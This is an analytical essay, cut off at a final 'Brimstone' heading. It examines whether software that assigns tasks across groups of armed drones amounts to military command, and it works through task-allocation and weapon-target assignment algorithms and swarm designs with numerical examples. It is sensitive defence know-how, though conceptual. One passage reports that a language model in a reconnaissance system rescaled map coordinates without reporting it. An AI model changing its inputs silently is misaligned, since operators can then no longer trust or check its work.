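# Mission-level autonomy over groups of drones: between controlling a weapon and commanding a force

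## Controlling a weapon and commanding a force

Mission-level autonomy, or mission autonomy, is software that plans how one or more uncrewed vehicles will reach a goal set by a person. It chooses routes and assigns tasks, while separate and much older software keeps each vehicle flying or sailing. Mission autonomy that assigns tasks across several vehicles is called a group controller, and it may run on one computer or be spread over all the vehicles. A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another, so fifty drones flown by fifty pilots are not a swarm.

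Armed forces want this software largely because drones take many people to operate. *Defining Autonomy*, a June 2026 brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, estimates that one successful strike in Ukraine by a first-person-view drone (a small attack drone whose pilot steers by its camera picture) takes three to six people. Each drone needs a pilot, and the crew also includes someone who watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to attack. At that rate, eight simultaneous strikes would take 24 to 48 people, minus any the crews could share.

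A group controller is expected to cut that number sharply, but the work those people did still has to be done. Some of it was steering, and the rest was deciding which drone goes where, which target can wait and which aircraft is worth losing. In an army, someone in command normally makes such decisions. The central question about these systems is therefore whether control over a group is the point at which autonomy in weapons becomes a form of command.

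### Three layers of software

Suppose a captain has to get a convoy along a valley road at dawn. According to intelligence reports, there are two or three rocket launchers somewhere on the slopes. The captain has eight drones, all with cameras. Three also carry radio relays, and the other five carry warheads. The order is to find the launchers, destroy them before the convoy arrives, keep the road under watch throughout, and stay away from the village at the northern end.

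Each drone has an autopilot that takes in a point on the map, a height and a speed. It reads the drone's motion sensors many times a second and adjusts the motors to match. If a crosswind pushes the drone left, the autopilot brings it back. Nothing in the autopilot represents a launcher, a convoy or the other seven drones.

The group controller sits above the eight autopilots. It keeps a list of jobs and a list of drones, with each drone's position, battery and payload. At the start it might divide the valley into strips and give each drone one to search. When recognition software labels a shape on camera as a launcher, the controller sends the nearest armed drone, perhaps with a second in case the first misses, and spreads the others out to cover the gap. It typically chooses these assignments by scoring possible pairings of drone and job and searching for a set with a high total score.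 If a drone is lost, the controller repeats the calculation with the remaining seven.

Above that is the battle-management system, which tracks the wider fight, including where friendly units are, which airspace the artillery is about to fire through, and who else is hunting the same launchers. Ukraine's Delta is the best-known example. According to CSIS, volunteers began it in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers in Donbas, and it now takes in reports from drones, commercial satellites, acoustic sensors, allied intelligence and civilians writing to a chatbot. The Pentagon's nearest counterpart is the Maven Smart System, although CSIS describes it as a tool for intelligence and targeting that does not yet plan missions or direct large numbers of uncrewed vehicles. The US Army is also building its own system. According to its *Army launches data operations center to give warfighters the decisive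 edge*, artillery observers in Hawaii used a prototype in February 2026 to send a request for fire digitally from their observation post.

CSIS instead recognises two levels, the platform and an "orchestration" layer above it that covers everything from fusing intelligence to assigning tasks. For the question of command, it helps to split the upper level, because Delta, as CSIS describes it today, mostly gives information to people, who then decide, while a group controller sends instructions to machines. In the valley, the battle-management system warns the captain that friendly shells will cross the southern ridge at ten past five, and the group controller moves the drones out of the way.

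The distinction between autopilot and mission autonomy also applies to a single aircraft. A drone that accepts a goal, plans its own route, finds the target and chooses how to strike it has mission autonomy even if it flies alone. CSIS says that nobody has fielded a drone that does all of this, and that Russia has come closest with the V2U. In the same brief, it calls the V2U "fully autonomous", which is hard to reconcile with the first claim. Part of the difficulty is the word "autonomous". *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, an article in the online defence journal War on the Rocks, defines autonomy in its simplest form as a machine's ability to perform a task without human input. On that definition, calling a drone autonomous means little unless the task is specified. For example, a drone that can hold its height autonomously may be unable to tell a launcher from a lorry.

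### What armed forces mean by command

Armed forces use the word "command" narrowly. The US Department of Defense's *DOD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms* (2021) defines it as the authority that a commander "lawfully exercises over subordinates by virtue of rank or assignment". The Joint Chiefs of Staff have since issued an edition dated December 2025, but the US Army's *Mission Command* (2019) uses the same wording as the 2021 edition, and the Australian Defence Force's *Command* (2024) uses nearly the same wording.

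Command is a legal power that a person receives through a chain of appointments. In Australia, the Defence Act 1903 gives it to the Chief of the Defence Force, who assigns portions of it to other commanders. The US Army says, "An individual person commands, not an organization or a headquarters."

Control means regulating forces so that they carry out the commander's intent. It includes gathering and passing on information, coordinating units and adjusting their actions as reports come back. The US Army considers control more science than art, because it deals largely with things a staff can measure, and considers command more art than science. Engineers use "control" more narrowly, for the feedback that holds an aircraft level. Much of what a group controller does with eight drones looks like control in the military sense.

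Command and control, or C2, joins the two. The Pentagon defines it as the exercise of "authority and direction by a properly designated commander" over forces to accomplish a mission. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022) summarizes this as how the department makes operational decisions. A *C2 system* is the facilities, equipment, communications, procedures and personnel that a commander needs to plan and direct operations. Software can be classed as equipment, but the system also includes the commander's staff, who can make decisions in the commander's name when the commander has delegated that authority. We therefore learn very little about how much the group controller decides by classing it as equipment.

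The Australian Defence Force draws a more useful distinction between what a commander *has*, which is responsibility, authority and accountability, and what a commander *does*, which is make decisions and lead. Commanders are accountable for what happens under their command regardless of their personal knowledge, contribution or fault. The Australians illustrate this with General Joseph Votel, then head of US Central Command, who testified to a Senate committee in March 2017 about a raid in Yemen in which a serviceman died, an aircraft was lost and there were between four and twelve civilian casualties. "I am responsible for this mission," Votel said. A planning program cannot be accountable in this way, since a committee cannot usefully summon it and a court cannot try it.

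Software holds no rank or appointment, so there is little to argue about over whether it "has" command. The Australians go further, saying that command "depends on actions only human beings can perform, despite the advance of technology". They offer little argument for this beyond describing commanding as feeling and moralising as well as thinking and acting, so the claim is better read as a ruling about who may command than as a finding about what machines can do.

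The "does" side is less clear-cut. Leading means giving people purpose and motivation, often when they are frightened and short of sleep. Drones need neither, so a commander whose human subordinates are replaced by machines no longer has to do a large part of the job, and what remains is making decisions.

### Authority and discretion

Discretion is the range of choices that a person or program makes without asking anyone, with or without the legal authority to make them. A lieutenant whose colonel insists on approving every shot has authority but hardly any discretion, while a sentry who opens fire against orders exercises discretion without authority. A program can have a great deal of discretion, but any authority for its choices belongs to the people who started it.

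A US Army teaching example shows how authority passes from one leader to the next. In the Argonne forest on 8 October 1918, German fire killed the lieutenant leading Corporal Alvin York's platoon. Sergeant Harry Parsons assumed command and sent several squads around the German flank. When a machine gun then killed six of that party and wounded three, York was the highest-ranking man not hit, and he took charge of the remaining seven. Rank determined who took command next, without an order from above.

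Engineers can build something similar into a swarm. If the drone that hosts the group controller crashes, another can take over its list of jobs. The function passes on much as it did among the Americans in 1918, but no authority passes with it, because the first drone never had any.

Delegation differs for the same reason. On both the American and the Australian accounts, a commander who delegates to a sergeant remains responsible for the result. The sergeant also becomes answerable to the commander. If the commander hands the same choices to a group controller instead, no additional person becomes answerable.

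### Five tests of command

American and Australian accounts of what commanders do suggest five questions to ask about anything, human or not, that directs a force. Neither country publishes a checklist for recognising command in something that has not been appointed as a commander.

Does it divide resources among tasks? Allocating resources is part of the ordinary work of command in both countries' doctrine.

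Does the system rank goals against each other? The Australian Defence Force gives its officers a ranking. In training, people generally come before equipment, and equipment before the mission. On operations, the mission generally comes first, then people, then equipment.

One test of whether a system is commanding a force is whether it accepts losses. The US Army expects commanders to weigh risk to the force against the benefit they hope for, and gives the example of a frontal attack that loses troops but pins the enemy in place while other troops go around.

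Commanding means directing subordinates who use their own judgement, so one test of whether a system commands is whether those it directs also make decisions. A gunner aims a gun but does not command it, because the gun makes no decisions.

One test of whether a group of drones is commanded like a force is whether it continues without new orders. According to the US Department of Defense, commanders issue a statement of intent so that subordinates can act "without further orders, even when the operation does not unfold as planned". In the US Army, subordinates must use their initiative within the commander's intent when orders no longer fit the situation.

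Meeting one of the five tests is little evidence that a system exercises command. The program that runs the lifts in an office tower divides cars among calls and works all day without orders, but nobody considers it a commander. The table applies all five tests to the group controller and three more familiar cases.

| | Homing missile | Group controller with eight drones | Drone platoon leader | Theatre commander |
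|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divides resources among tasks | No, it has only itself | Yes, drones among searching, striking and watching | Yes, crews and drones | Yes, whole formations |
| Ranks goals | No | In part, using weights that people set | Yes, within the captain's order | Yes, and sets many of the goals |
| Accepts losses | No, the launch settled that | Yes, of machines at least | Yes, of machines and people | Yes, on a large scale |
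| Directs others that decide | No | Depends on the drones | Yes | Yes, other commanders |
| Goes on without new orders | Only to finish one attack | Yes, within limits set beforehand | Yes, within intent | Yes, within political direction |
| Holds lawful authority | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The homing missile is the clearest example of a weapon that does not exercise command. After launch, its seeker tracks a heat source or radar reflection, and its guidance system moves the fins to keep that source ahead. It may reject a decoy flare in favour of an engine, which is a choice of a sort, and it may choose wrongly. But the person who fired it had already chosen the target and the moment, and decided that the target was worth a missile.

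A theatre commander just as clearly commands a force. A US combatant commander, the officer in charge of a region such as the Middle East, has authority to organise forces, assign tasks and designate objectives. The Pentagon defines this authority as nontransferable.

A platoon leader with eight drone crews works on a far smaller scale but still passes every test. Told to clear the valley, the lieutenant sends five crews to search and keeps three on the road. When a launcher turns up, the lieutenant may have to pull two of those three off the road for a while. If another launcher is close to the village, the lieutenant may decide not to attack it. The pilots make decisions too, and one may report from the picture that the supposed launcher is actually a tractor.

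In this case, the group controller has the lieutenant's job. At twenty past five, one launcher is burning, or perhaps only smoking. A second has appeared on the far slope, and one armed drone has gone down. The software can send another drone at the first launcher to make sure it is destroyed, send that drone at the new launcher, or leave it over the road, where the convoy is due in fifteen minutes. The software makes a choice that a human platoon leader would have had to make and that a missile never makes.

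It is less obvious whether the software has *ranked* the goals. Someone gave it numbers beforehand, with points for a destroyed launcher and for each minute of watching the road, so one could say that the people who chose the numbers did the ranking and the program only worked out the sum. One could equally say that the comparison was first made inside the program, because nobody had foreseen a doubtful kill, a new target and a missing drone all at once.

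The test of directing others is just as hard to apply, because the same group controller could fail it with one set of drones and pass it with another. If the eight drones only fly to the points they receive, the controller resembles a gunner with eight barrels. If each drone can identify targets itself and break off an attack on a tractor, the controller is directing drones that also make decisions.

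Decisions about which drones to risk can lead to human losses, although these decisions look easier because nobody is aboard. The scoring assigns each drone a value, and the software sacrifices it when the return is high enough. But leaving the road unwatched puts the soldiers in the convoy at risk, and the choice of approach route may do the same to the village.

### In, on and out of the loop

Most public discussion of autonomous weapons uses a different vocabulary. The "loop" is the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking. A person is *in the loop* if the weapon waits for their approval before each attack. A person is *on the loop* if the weapon attacks without waiting for approval, but they watch it and can stop it. A person is *out of the loop* if, once the weapon is running, nobody approves its attacks and nobody can stop them.

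These phrases work reasonably well for a single engagement, meaning an attack by one weapon on one target, because they describe a person's role in one decision. A group makes many kinds of decisions at the same time. The captain in the valley might approve every strike, watch the search pattern on a screen with the power to change it, and have no say in which drone relays whose radio signal. The captain is then in the loop, on the loop and out of it at once. If a ridge blocks the link to three of the drones, the captain's role changes for those three but not for the other five.

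Approving strikes also gives a person less control than it seems to, because they can approve every attack in a mission without ever deciding how the force is used. When the controller proposes sending drone six against the second launcher, the captain sees a target and a yes-or-no choice, but the screen may not show that drone six would stop watching the road. Eight drones can be divided among three kinds of job in 3^8, or 6,561, ways, even before allowing for warheads and batteries, and the captain is ruling on only one of them.

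The Australian Defence Force warns its officers that a series of small, seemingly unrelated decisions can change the level of risk without the commander noticing. Its example is a unit on a low-priority task that keeps giving up elements to support others until it can no longer do its own job. It recommends constant communication between commander and subordinate, since the subordinate will often see the problem first. A group controller could strip the watch on the road in the same way, through a series of individually sensible reassignments, and it will raise an alarm only if someone has programmed it to.

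People who write about whole forces use the phrases even more loosely. CSIS foresees militaries pulling people back from the front, "first to remote-control stations and eventually onto the loop rather than in it". At that scale "the loop" means something like the running of a battle rather than a single attack, and being "on" it could describe anyone from an operator ready to press a stop button to a general reading reports.

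CSIS argues that the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon system should cover the software that directs weapons, and that such software will soon select and engage targets without a human operator in the loop. *The drone is not the weapon. The software commanding it is* (2026), a short notice of the CSIS brief in Small Wars Journal, claims that the software is already selecting and engaging targets "in the functional sense". How much of it does so today has to be established with evidence for each system. Both publications use the verb "command", and CSIS places lethal decisions in "the software that commands" the drone. Under the dictionary definition, that can only be a figure of speech. Under the five tests, it might fairly describe what happened over the valley at twenty past five, or it might overstate what a very good sorting program did.

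## How software assigns drones to tasks and targets

A group controller decides which robot should do which job. The research field that studies this problem is called multi-robot task allocation. *A formal analysis and taxonomy of task allocation in multi-robot systems* (Gerkey and Matarić, 2004) gave the field its usual classification. It separates robots that do one job at a time from robots that do several, jobs for one robot from jobs that need a team, and software that assigns jobs only for the present moment from software that also plans ahead.

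All of these occur in the valley example. One drone can watch a stretch of road, but destroying a launcher may take two, in which case the software has to score pairs of drones as well as single ones. A drone that relays radio while it searches does two jobs at once. A controller that assigns drones only to current tasks will send the nearest armed drone at every launcher it finds, while one that plans ahead may keep a drone back for the last kilometre of the convoy's route.

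How hard the problem is depends on its category. If each drone does one task, each task takes one drone and the software doesn't plan ahead, a computer can find the best assignment quickly. Gerkey and Matarić solved random problems with 300 robots and 300 tasks in under a second on a 700-megahertz processor. If tasks need teams or the software plans ahead, the problem becomes NP-hard, which means that no known method always finds the best answer without the computing time growing extremely fast as the numbers of drones and tasks increase.

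Gerkey and Matarić define the score for pairing a robot with a job as the expected quality of the work minus its expected cost, so a robot that would do a job with quality 20 at cost 10 gets the same score as one that would do it with quality 15 at cost 5. Designers have to include every relevant factor in that single number, and Gerkey and Matarić warn that the effects of leaving something out can be "detrimental, if not catastrophic".

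Their classification also assumes that tasks are independent, meaning that the value of one does not depend on what happens with another. *A comprehensive taxonomy for multi-robot task allocation* later extended it to tasks that affect each other, such as attacks by several drones on the same target.

### Optimisers, auctions and bundles

Suppose two of the captain's drones must split two jobs, watching the road and searching the far slope. Drone 1 scores 9 for the road and 8 for the slope. Drone 2 has a weak battery and scores 8 for the road but only 2 for the slope.

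A central optimiser collects all four scores on one computer and chooses the assignment with the highest total. Sending drone 1 to the road and drone 2 to the slope gives 9 + 2 = 11, and the reverse gives 8 + 8 = 16. So drone 1 goes to the slope, even though it scores higher on the road. With more drones, the computer can use the Hungarian method, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, to find the best total without listing every possibility. The computation this takes grows roughly as the cube of the number of drones.

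An auction can reach the same answer with fewer messages. Each job has a price that starts at zero, and each drone's software bids for the job with the largest score minus price. Both drones bid for the road, so its price rises. Once the price passes 1, drone 1's score minus price for the road falls below the 8 it can get on the slope, so it switches. Drone 2 still gains almost 7 from the road, so it stays and the bidding stops. The total score is again 16.

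Gerkey and Matarić noticed that the usual form of this auction assigns every task, however poor the best bid, because it assumes that "it is always better to execute a task than not execute it". That is reasonable for delivering parcels, but for attacks it settles in advance whether to strike a target at all, which an officer would expect to be asked.

The best-known method for fleets with no central computer comes from Choi, Brunet and How (2009), in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*. In its simplest version, which uses no prices, each drone bids its plain score for one job and sends its radio neighbours the highest bid it has received or made for every job. In the example, drone 1's bid of 9 for the road beats drone 2's bid of 8, so drone 2 takes the slope. The total score is 11, the same as from a greedy procedure that repeatedly assigns the highest-scoring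 remaining pair of drone and job.

The consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA) lets each drone line up several jobs. The drone builds an ordered list, called the bundle, by repeatedly adding the job that most increases its total score, provided its bid for that job beats the highest bid it knows of. Neighbouring drones then compare their records of which drone has the highest bid for each job. A drone that has lost a job drops it and every job it added afterwards, because it calculated the scores of those later jobs for a route that included the lost one. It then builds its list again. The process ends when the records stop changing.

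Choi and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions on the scores, this always ends with no two drones holding the same job. They also proved that the total score is at least half the best possible. The 11 out of 16 above is about 69%. Drones can reach a conflict-free assignment even if they have different information about the situation, but the one-half guarantee holds only if they score jobs using the same information.

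The main condition is diminishing returns, which means a job must never become more valuable because a drone already has other jobs on its list. Military jobs often break this rule. Flying over the ridge to locate a launcher may be worth little by itself, and attacking the launcher without a location may be worth nothing, but the attack becomes valuable once the search is on the list. Engineers can adjust the bids so that the agreement procedure still works, as *Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations* (2026) does for satellite observations. The satellites then agree on a plan, but their bids differ from the scores the designers first wrote.

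### Weapons against targets

The military version of the problem is older than the drones, and its name is weapon-target assignment. In its basic form, the software picks the assignment that minimises

Σ_j v_j × Π_i (1 − p_ij)^(x_ij)

where v_j is the value of target j, p_ij is the chance that weapon i destroys it, and x_ij is 1 if weapon i attacks target j and 0 if it does not. The product is the chance that the target survives everything sent at it. Multiplying by the target's value and summing over all targets gives the value that the enemy can expect to have left. The formula treats the attacks as independent, so it will overrate a second drone if the same jammer would stop both.

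Suppose four identical drones each have a 0.6 chance of destroying a target, and targets A, B and C are worth 10, 6 and 3 points. The first drone sent to A destroys 6 points on average. A second drone there matters only if the first fails, so it adds 0.4 × 6 = 2.4. The first and second drones would add 3.6 and 1.44 at B, and 1.8 and 0.72 at C. The four largest gains are 6, 3.6, 2.4 and 1.8, so the best plan sends two drones to A and one each to B and C, for an expected 13.8 points out of 19.

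If the value of B rises from 6 to 9, a second drone at B adds 2.16 points, more than the 1.8 a drone would add at C. The best plan then sends two drones to A, two to B and none to C, for 15.96 points. The plan changes when B's value passes 7.5. C gets no drone even though nobody changed its value or gave any instruction about it. If C is a mortar within range of the road, the convoy now has to drive past it.

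This example is easy because the drones are identical, so picking the largest gain each time gives the best plan. When each drone has a different chance against each target, that method can miss the best plan. Checking every plan takes too long even for fairly small groups. There are 10^20 ways to send twenty different drones at ten targets, and a computer that checked a billion plans a second would need over 3,000 years. Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved in 1986 that the general problem is NP-complete. *How Best to Handle a Dicey Situation* (2014), a paper on a related problem in handling hazardous material, showed that software can get as close to the best answer as the user likes, in reasonable time, if the number of targets is fixed. Large real-time systems generally have to use good plans that may not be the best.

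Ordinary auctions without a central computer also suit weapons poorly, because they give each job to a single winner. *Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having each unit bid the extra value its weapon would add, given the weapons already assigned. In the example, the bids for A would fall from 6 to 2.4 to 0.96, and several drones could win a place on the same target. Each unit has information only about its own weapons, and the whole group shares only a list of targets and their values. In the four researchers' own simulations, the method found better plans than two earlier methods while sending fewer messages. Two of the researchers work for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group.

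### When drones and messages go missing

Without a central computer, the drones must detect that one is gone before they can replan. In *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims*, Horaira (2026) simulated drones that take up positions to form a picture in the sky, and destroyed some without alerting the rest. Each drone keeps renewing a claim to its position, and neighbours pass the claims along. If the renewals stop, the claim fades until the position looks free.

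After losing half its drones, the simulated swarm restored the picture in 96–100% of runs at normal difficulty. A bundle-style method with the same fading claims restored it faster, so the fading seems to matter more than the exact rule for choosing positions.

Half a swarm cannot fill every position, so it restores the picture by filling the most important ones. Horaira's software ranks positions by a geometric rule that spreads points evenly over the shape. For a military force, somebody would have to specify in advance which jobs a shrinking group gives up first, whereas a platoon leader can decide on the spot based on what has just happened.

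Lost messages cause more trouble than lost drones in some of these methods. In *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, Lott and Honary (2026) had four simulated robots divide ten known locations among themselves. They counted how often the robots settled on a complete plan, with no gaps or duplicates, and kept to it. Using a version of the bundle algorithm that does not need robots to exchange messages in step, the robots did this in 98 of 100 trials with perfect radio. With half the messages lost, they reached a complete plan in 35 trials and kept to it in 9.

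Two other methods still succeeded every time. In one, each robot runs the same central calculation on the same starting data, so all four reach the same plan without exchanging a message. This works if every robot has every location at the start, as it did in that test. Over the valley, one drone may have detected a launcher that the other seven have not. Duplicate assignments would also do more harm there, because if two drones assign themselves the same launcher, another launcher may be left without a drone.

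Bad radio also changes how far ahead a group should plan. In a companion study, *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications*, Lott and Honary (2026) varied the number of jobs each robot could line up. For the bundle algorithm, lists of up to twelve jobs gave the least total travel with perfect radio. With a quarter of the messages lost, lists of two were best, and staying with twelve meant 14.4% more travel. If engineers tune a group on a test range with little radio interference, its settings may therefore be wrong when jamming starts.

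*CC-OPI* (2026) points out that keeping every drone in radio contact turns capable rescue drones into relays when radio ranges are 250 metres or less. It proposes instead that drones exchange plans when they happen to meet. Changing plans also takes up working time, because a drone does no work while flying between jobs. In a disaster-response simulation, *Mission Capability-Aware UAV Swarm Coordination for Autonomous Disaster Response* (2026) cut reassignments to about 4, from between 7 and 15 under simpler rules, by moving a drone only when a region lacked something it needed. That rule is also a human choice, and in another mission it might leave a drone in place for too long.

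### The numbers people supply

The table returns to the four drones and changes one input at a time. Each row gives the best plan for that change.

| Change | Drones at A | At B | At C | Held back | Expected value destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 13.8 |
| B's value rises from 6 to 9 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 15.96 |
| Each drone sent costs 2 points | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 12.0 |
| Software is 65% sure what B is, and needs 70% | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11.16 |
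| No drone may attack A | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 7.56 |

The value assigned to a drone determines whether the group keeps a reserve. If a drone is worth 2 points, the 1.8 points available at C do not justify losing one. If it is worth 4, only one drone flies. Mammadov and colleagues add the weapons' cost to the value of the surviving targets, so someone has to decide beforehand how many points a weapon is worth. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) also describes an alternative that treats cost as a separate goal and lists the best plan at each level of spending. Here the list would show 6 points for one drone, 9.6 for two, 12 for three and 13.8 for four. A commander could pick from that list without assigning a point value to a drone.

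Confidence thresholds determine which objects become targets. In *UAV-SwarmAgent*, Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated reconnaissance system a threshold between 0.55 and 0.74 for each kind of incident, and chose these thresholds on the same maps they used for the tests. In the wildfire missions, typically only 57% of the pictures the drones reported showed the fire. A person looking through the pictures can discard the others, but if a group controller took its targets directly from such reports, the threshold would determine how many wrong ones it attacked.

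The software may still choose a penalized assignment, but never a forbidden one. Suppose A stands near the village, and the designers subtract 5 points from any plan that attacks it. The best plan still attacks A, because it scores 13.8 − 5 = 8.8, while the best plan that spares A scores 7.56. The penalty has to exceed 6.24 before the plan changes, and that threshold rises if someone later raises A's value. A ban holds whatever the other numbers are, so hard limits on targets need to be bans.

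Some judgements are built into the structure of the formula, where a commander is even less likely to look. Mammadov and colleagues let each weapon attack *at most* one target. One formulation in *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025), a paper on assigning interceptors with a language model, sends each interceptor at *exactly* one, so none can be held in reserve. The choice of goal is another such judgement. In Lott and Honary's study, going from lists of one job to lists of twelve cut the bundle algorithm's total travel by 19% but made the longest single route 45.6% longer. That would suit a commander short of batteries but not one short of time.

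Mammadov and colleagues write that advanced assignment algorithms "minimize collateral damage", but their own algorithm minimises surviving target value plus weapon costs. It accounts for harm to bystanders only if somebody has lowered a target's value or barred an attack because of that harm. Gerkey and Matarić warned about this kind of omission.

Research papers mostly take the inputs as given, but many different people might supply them. In the valley, the captain knows how much the road matters this morning. A targeting staff may have ranked launchers against radars weeks ago, and an engineer at the manufacturer may have set the confidence threshold using test pictures. Someone in procurement knows what a drone costs to buy, but that price is a poor guide to what it is worth to a captain who has eight. Quite possibly, nobody has ever looked at all these numbers together.

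### Changing the numbers in flight

A controller that replans with the same values is doing what its users expect. It may also need to update its estimates, which can have the same effect as changing a value. If jamming cuts each drone's chance of success from 0.6 to 0.3, the best plan for the original targets becomes three drones at A, one at B and none at C, even though only an estimate about the drones has changed.

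The software also needs a value for each new target that appears. *Intelligent Three Level Learning Architecture for Autonomous UAV Swarms* (2026), written for search and rescue, distinguishes between tasks the operator assigns and tasks the swarm discovers. The launcher that appeared on the far slope at twenty past five would be a discovered task. The simplest way to score it is to look up the value a person has set for launchers in general, which means that nobody has assessed the value of this particular launcher.

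Restrictions can lapse as well. *MATE-BT* (2026), a framework for teams of mixed robots, lets the mission policy reserve a task for one type of robot. If none of that type is left, the software opens the task to any remaining robot with some capability for it, and fills it according to the importance people gave the task. That is sensible for finding victims of a fire. But suppose the captain had reserved attacks near the village for the two drones with the best cameras, and both had crashed. The same rule would pass the attack to a drone with a worse camera, when the captain might have meant the better cameras as a condition for attacking at all, not a preference.

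Software can also alter an input by accident. In an early version of Sautenkov and colleagues' system, a language model rescaled the map coordinates without reporting it, which shifted every route. The researchers then moved that step into fixed code.

In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) propose a general rule that learned models may suggest and rank actions, fixed rules can veto them, and people set the intent and the constraints. The software, they write, "must never decide what counts as safe". They work for the company that makes the system, and they have tested its control of aircraft teams only in simulation. Still, the rule is useful for a group controller, which could recompute its plan at any time but would need human approval before changing a target's value or lifting a ban. The rule would be hard to follow out of radio contact, when nobody could give that approval.

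### Is it only arithmetic?

A sceptic could reply that people did all the judging when they chose the numbers. Anyone can check the table by hand, and if the drones leave C alone, it is because someone entered a 9. Staff officers have long compared options by scoring them, and nobody thinks this hands command to the score sheet.

The reply is right about who is responsible. It also describes the worked example correctly, because there the inputs settle the plan completely.

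In larger problems, the scores alone do not determine the plan. Given identical scores, the central optimiser put drone 1 on the slope, while the greedy auction put it on the road. When an exact answer would take too long to compute, the plan depends on which approximation the engineers chose and, without a central computer, on which messages got through. A commander could therefore supply every preference and still not determine which drone attacks which target. The choice between those plans is discretion in the sense used here, even if no one intended to give it to the software.

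People also probably don't have preferences as exact as the sum requires. With B at 9, C gets a drone if its value is above 3.6 and none if it is below. An officer can say that B matters more than C, perhaps much more, but very few could explain why C is a 3.5 rather than a 3.7. The program still requires a number, so past some level of precision the officer is guessing, and the program carries out the guess as if it were an order.

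Better displays would help with this. The controller could list the targets a plan leaves out, along with the smallest change that would assign a drone to each, so that the captain would read "C: no drone, unless B falls below 7.5" before approving the plan. Sautenkov and colleagues' system already shows the operator its planned waypoints before the drones leave, though they have not yet tested whether this helps operators catch mistakes. The captain would also need time to read the list, but *Fully Tensorized GPU-accelerated Multi-population Evolutionary Algorithm for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2025) describes weapon-target assignment as a problem that typically needs an answer within a few seconds.

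## Central controllers and self-organising swarms

One computer could assign jobs to the captain's eight drones, or the drones could divide the jobs among themselves. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, sorts the possibilities into four designs in *Commanding the Swarm* (2015).

Under central control, every drone reports to one planner, which sends each drone its task. Under hierarchical control, the planner instructs a few "squad" controllers, and each of those directs its own drones. Grosvenor and colleagues say their layered system has coordinated 200 aircraft in simulation. In distributed agreement, which Scharre calls coordination by consensus, the drones exchange votes or bids until they all hold the same answer, as in the bundle algorithm. In emergent coordination, each drone reacts to the drones near it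 without a shared plan, and a pattern forms, as in a flock of starlings.

### Three rules for a flock

The standard example of emergent coordination comes from computer animation. In 1987 Craig Reynolds published a way to put realistic flocks on screen without drawing a path for every bird. Each simulated bird has information only about its neighbours within a set distance, and it follows three rules:

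- Separation: steer away from any neighbour that is too close.
- Alignment: match the average speed and heading of the neighbours.
- Cohesion: steer towards the neighbours' average position.

Many times a second, the program turns each rule into a push in some direction, weights the three pushes and combines them. Suppose a drone is flying north and its neighbours, ahead and to the right, are flying north-east. Alignment and cohesion both push it right. If another drone is three metres off its right wing, separation pushes it left, and the weights determine which way it goes.

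The rules contain no reference to a flock. With an extra rule for avoiding obstacles, the flock will part around a pillar and close up behind it, although nobody programmed that manoeuvre. The rules also contain nothing about launchers or roads, so a military designer would have to add goals. Scharre suggests simulated "pheromones" that attract the drones to targets and repel them from threats.

### Agreeing on a number

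Drones without a central controller have to exchange messages to reach agreement. Suppose three drones are spread out along the ridge, and the outer two can each reach only the middle one by radio. They estimate the launcher's distance from the road at 400, 460 and 580 metres. In a simple protocol called average consensus, each drone sends its figure to its neighbours, then moves its own figure towards each neighbour's by a third of the difference between them.

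| Round | Drone 1 | Drone 2 | Drone 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 400 | 460 | 580 |
| 1 | 420 | 480 | 540 |
| 2 | 440 | 480 | 520 |
| 3 | 453 | 480 | 507 |

After twelve rounds, all three estimates are within a metre of 480, the average of the original three, even though drones 1 and 3 never exchanged a message.

Now suppose drone 1's first message never reaches drone 2. Drone 2 moves to 500 instead of 480, and the three eventually settle on about 487. They still agree, and nothing in their final figures shows that anything went wrong.

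A faulty drone does more damage, because if drone 3 keeps sending 580 and never adjusts, the other two will end up at 580 as well. Scharre writes that a swarm without a central controller "cannot be crippled or hijacked in toto", but under this protocol one broken or captured drone can mislead the whole group. Some protocols discard outlying reports, but they need more drones and more radio links.

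### What each design loses when something fails

| Design | Single point of failure | Data needs | Predictability | When radio fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central control | The planner | Every drone's reports must reach one place | Highest, since one program makes one plan | Drones that lose the planner need a fallback |
| Hierarchical control | Each squad controller, for its own squad | Squads can send summaries upwards | High within a squad | A squad can continue under its own controller |
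| Distributed agreement | None by design, but a faulty drone can mislead the rest | Repeated messages between neighbours | Lower, since lost messages can change the result | Separated groups may make conflicting plans |
| Emergent coordination | None | Only what each drone senses nearby | Lowest | Little changes if the drones sense each other without radio |

One radio link connects the operator to the group, and others connect the drones to one another. If the planner runs on a computer beside the captain, losing the operator's link also cuts the group off from the planner. If it runs on one of the drones, the group can keep working without the captain, but losing that drone may stop the whole group.

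Scharre argues that central and hierarchical planning find a good solution sooner but need more bandwidth. Air University's *Designing for Doctrine* warns that linked aircraft can come to rely too heavily on constant data exchange. Drones that coordinate by watching each other avoid this problem because there is no message to jam. The Russian V2U reportedly uses wing colours for this.

Bates and Quick (2025), in *Drones Aren't Swarming Yet*, think the bandwidth worry is misplaced. All 25 US Army officers and civilian specialists they interviewed cited it, but Bates and Quick think what's missing is software that lets drones keep a shared picture locally. Bates runs a company that licenses such software, so she has a commercial interest in this conclusion. They also say they have found no true swarm anywhere, but their definition excludes any group with a central controller or a leader drone.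 The definition used here is less strict and allows a swarm to follow a leader drone.

### Brimstone

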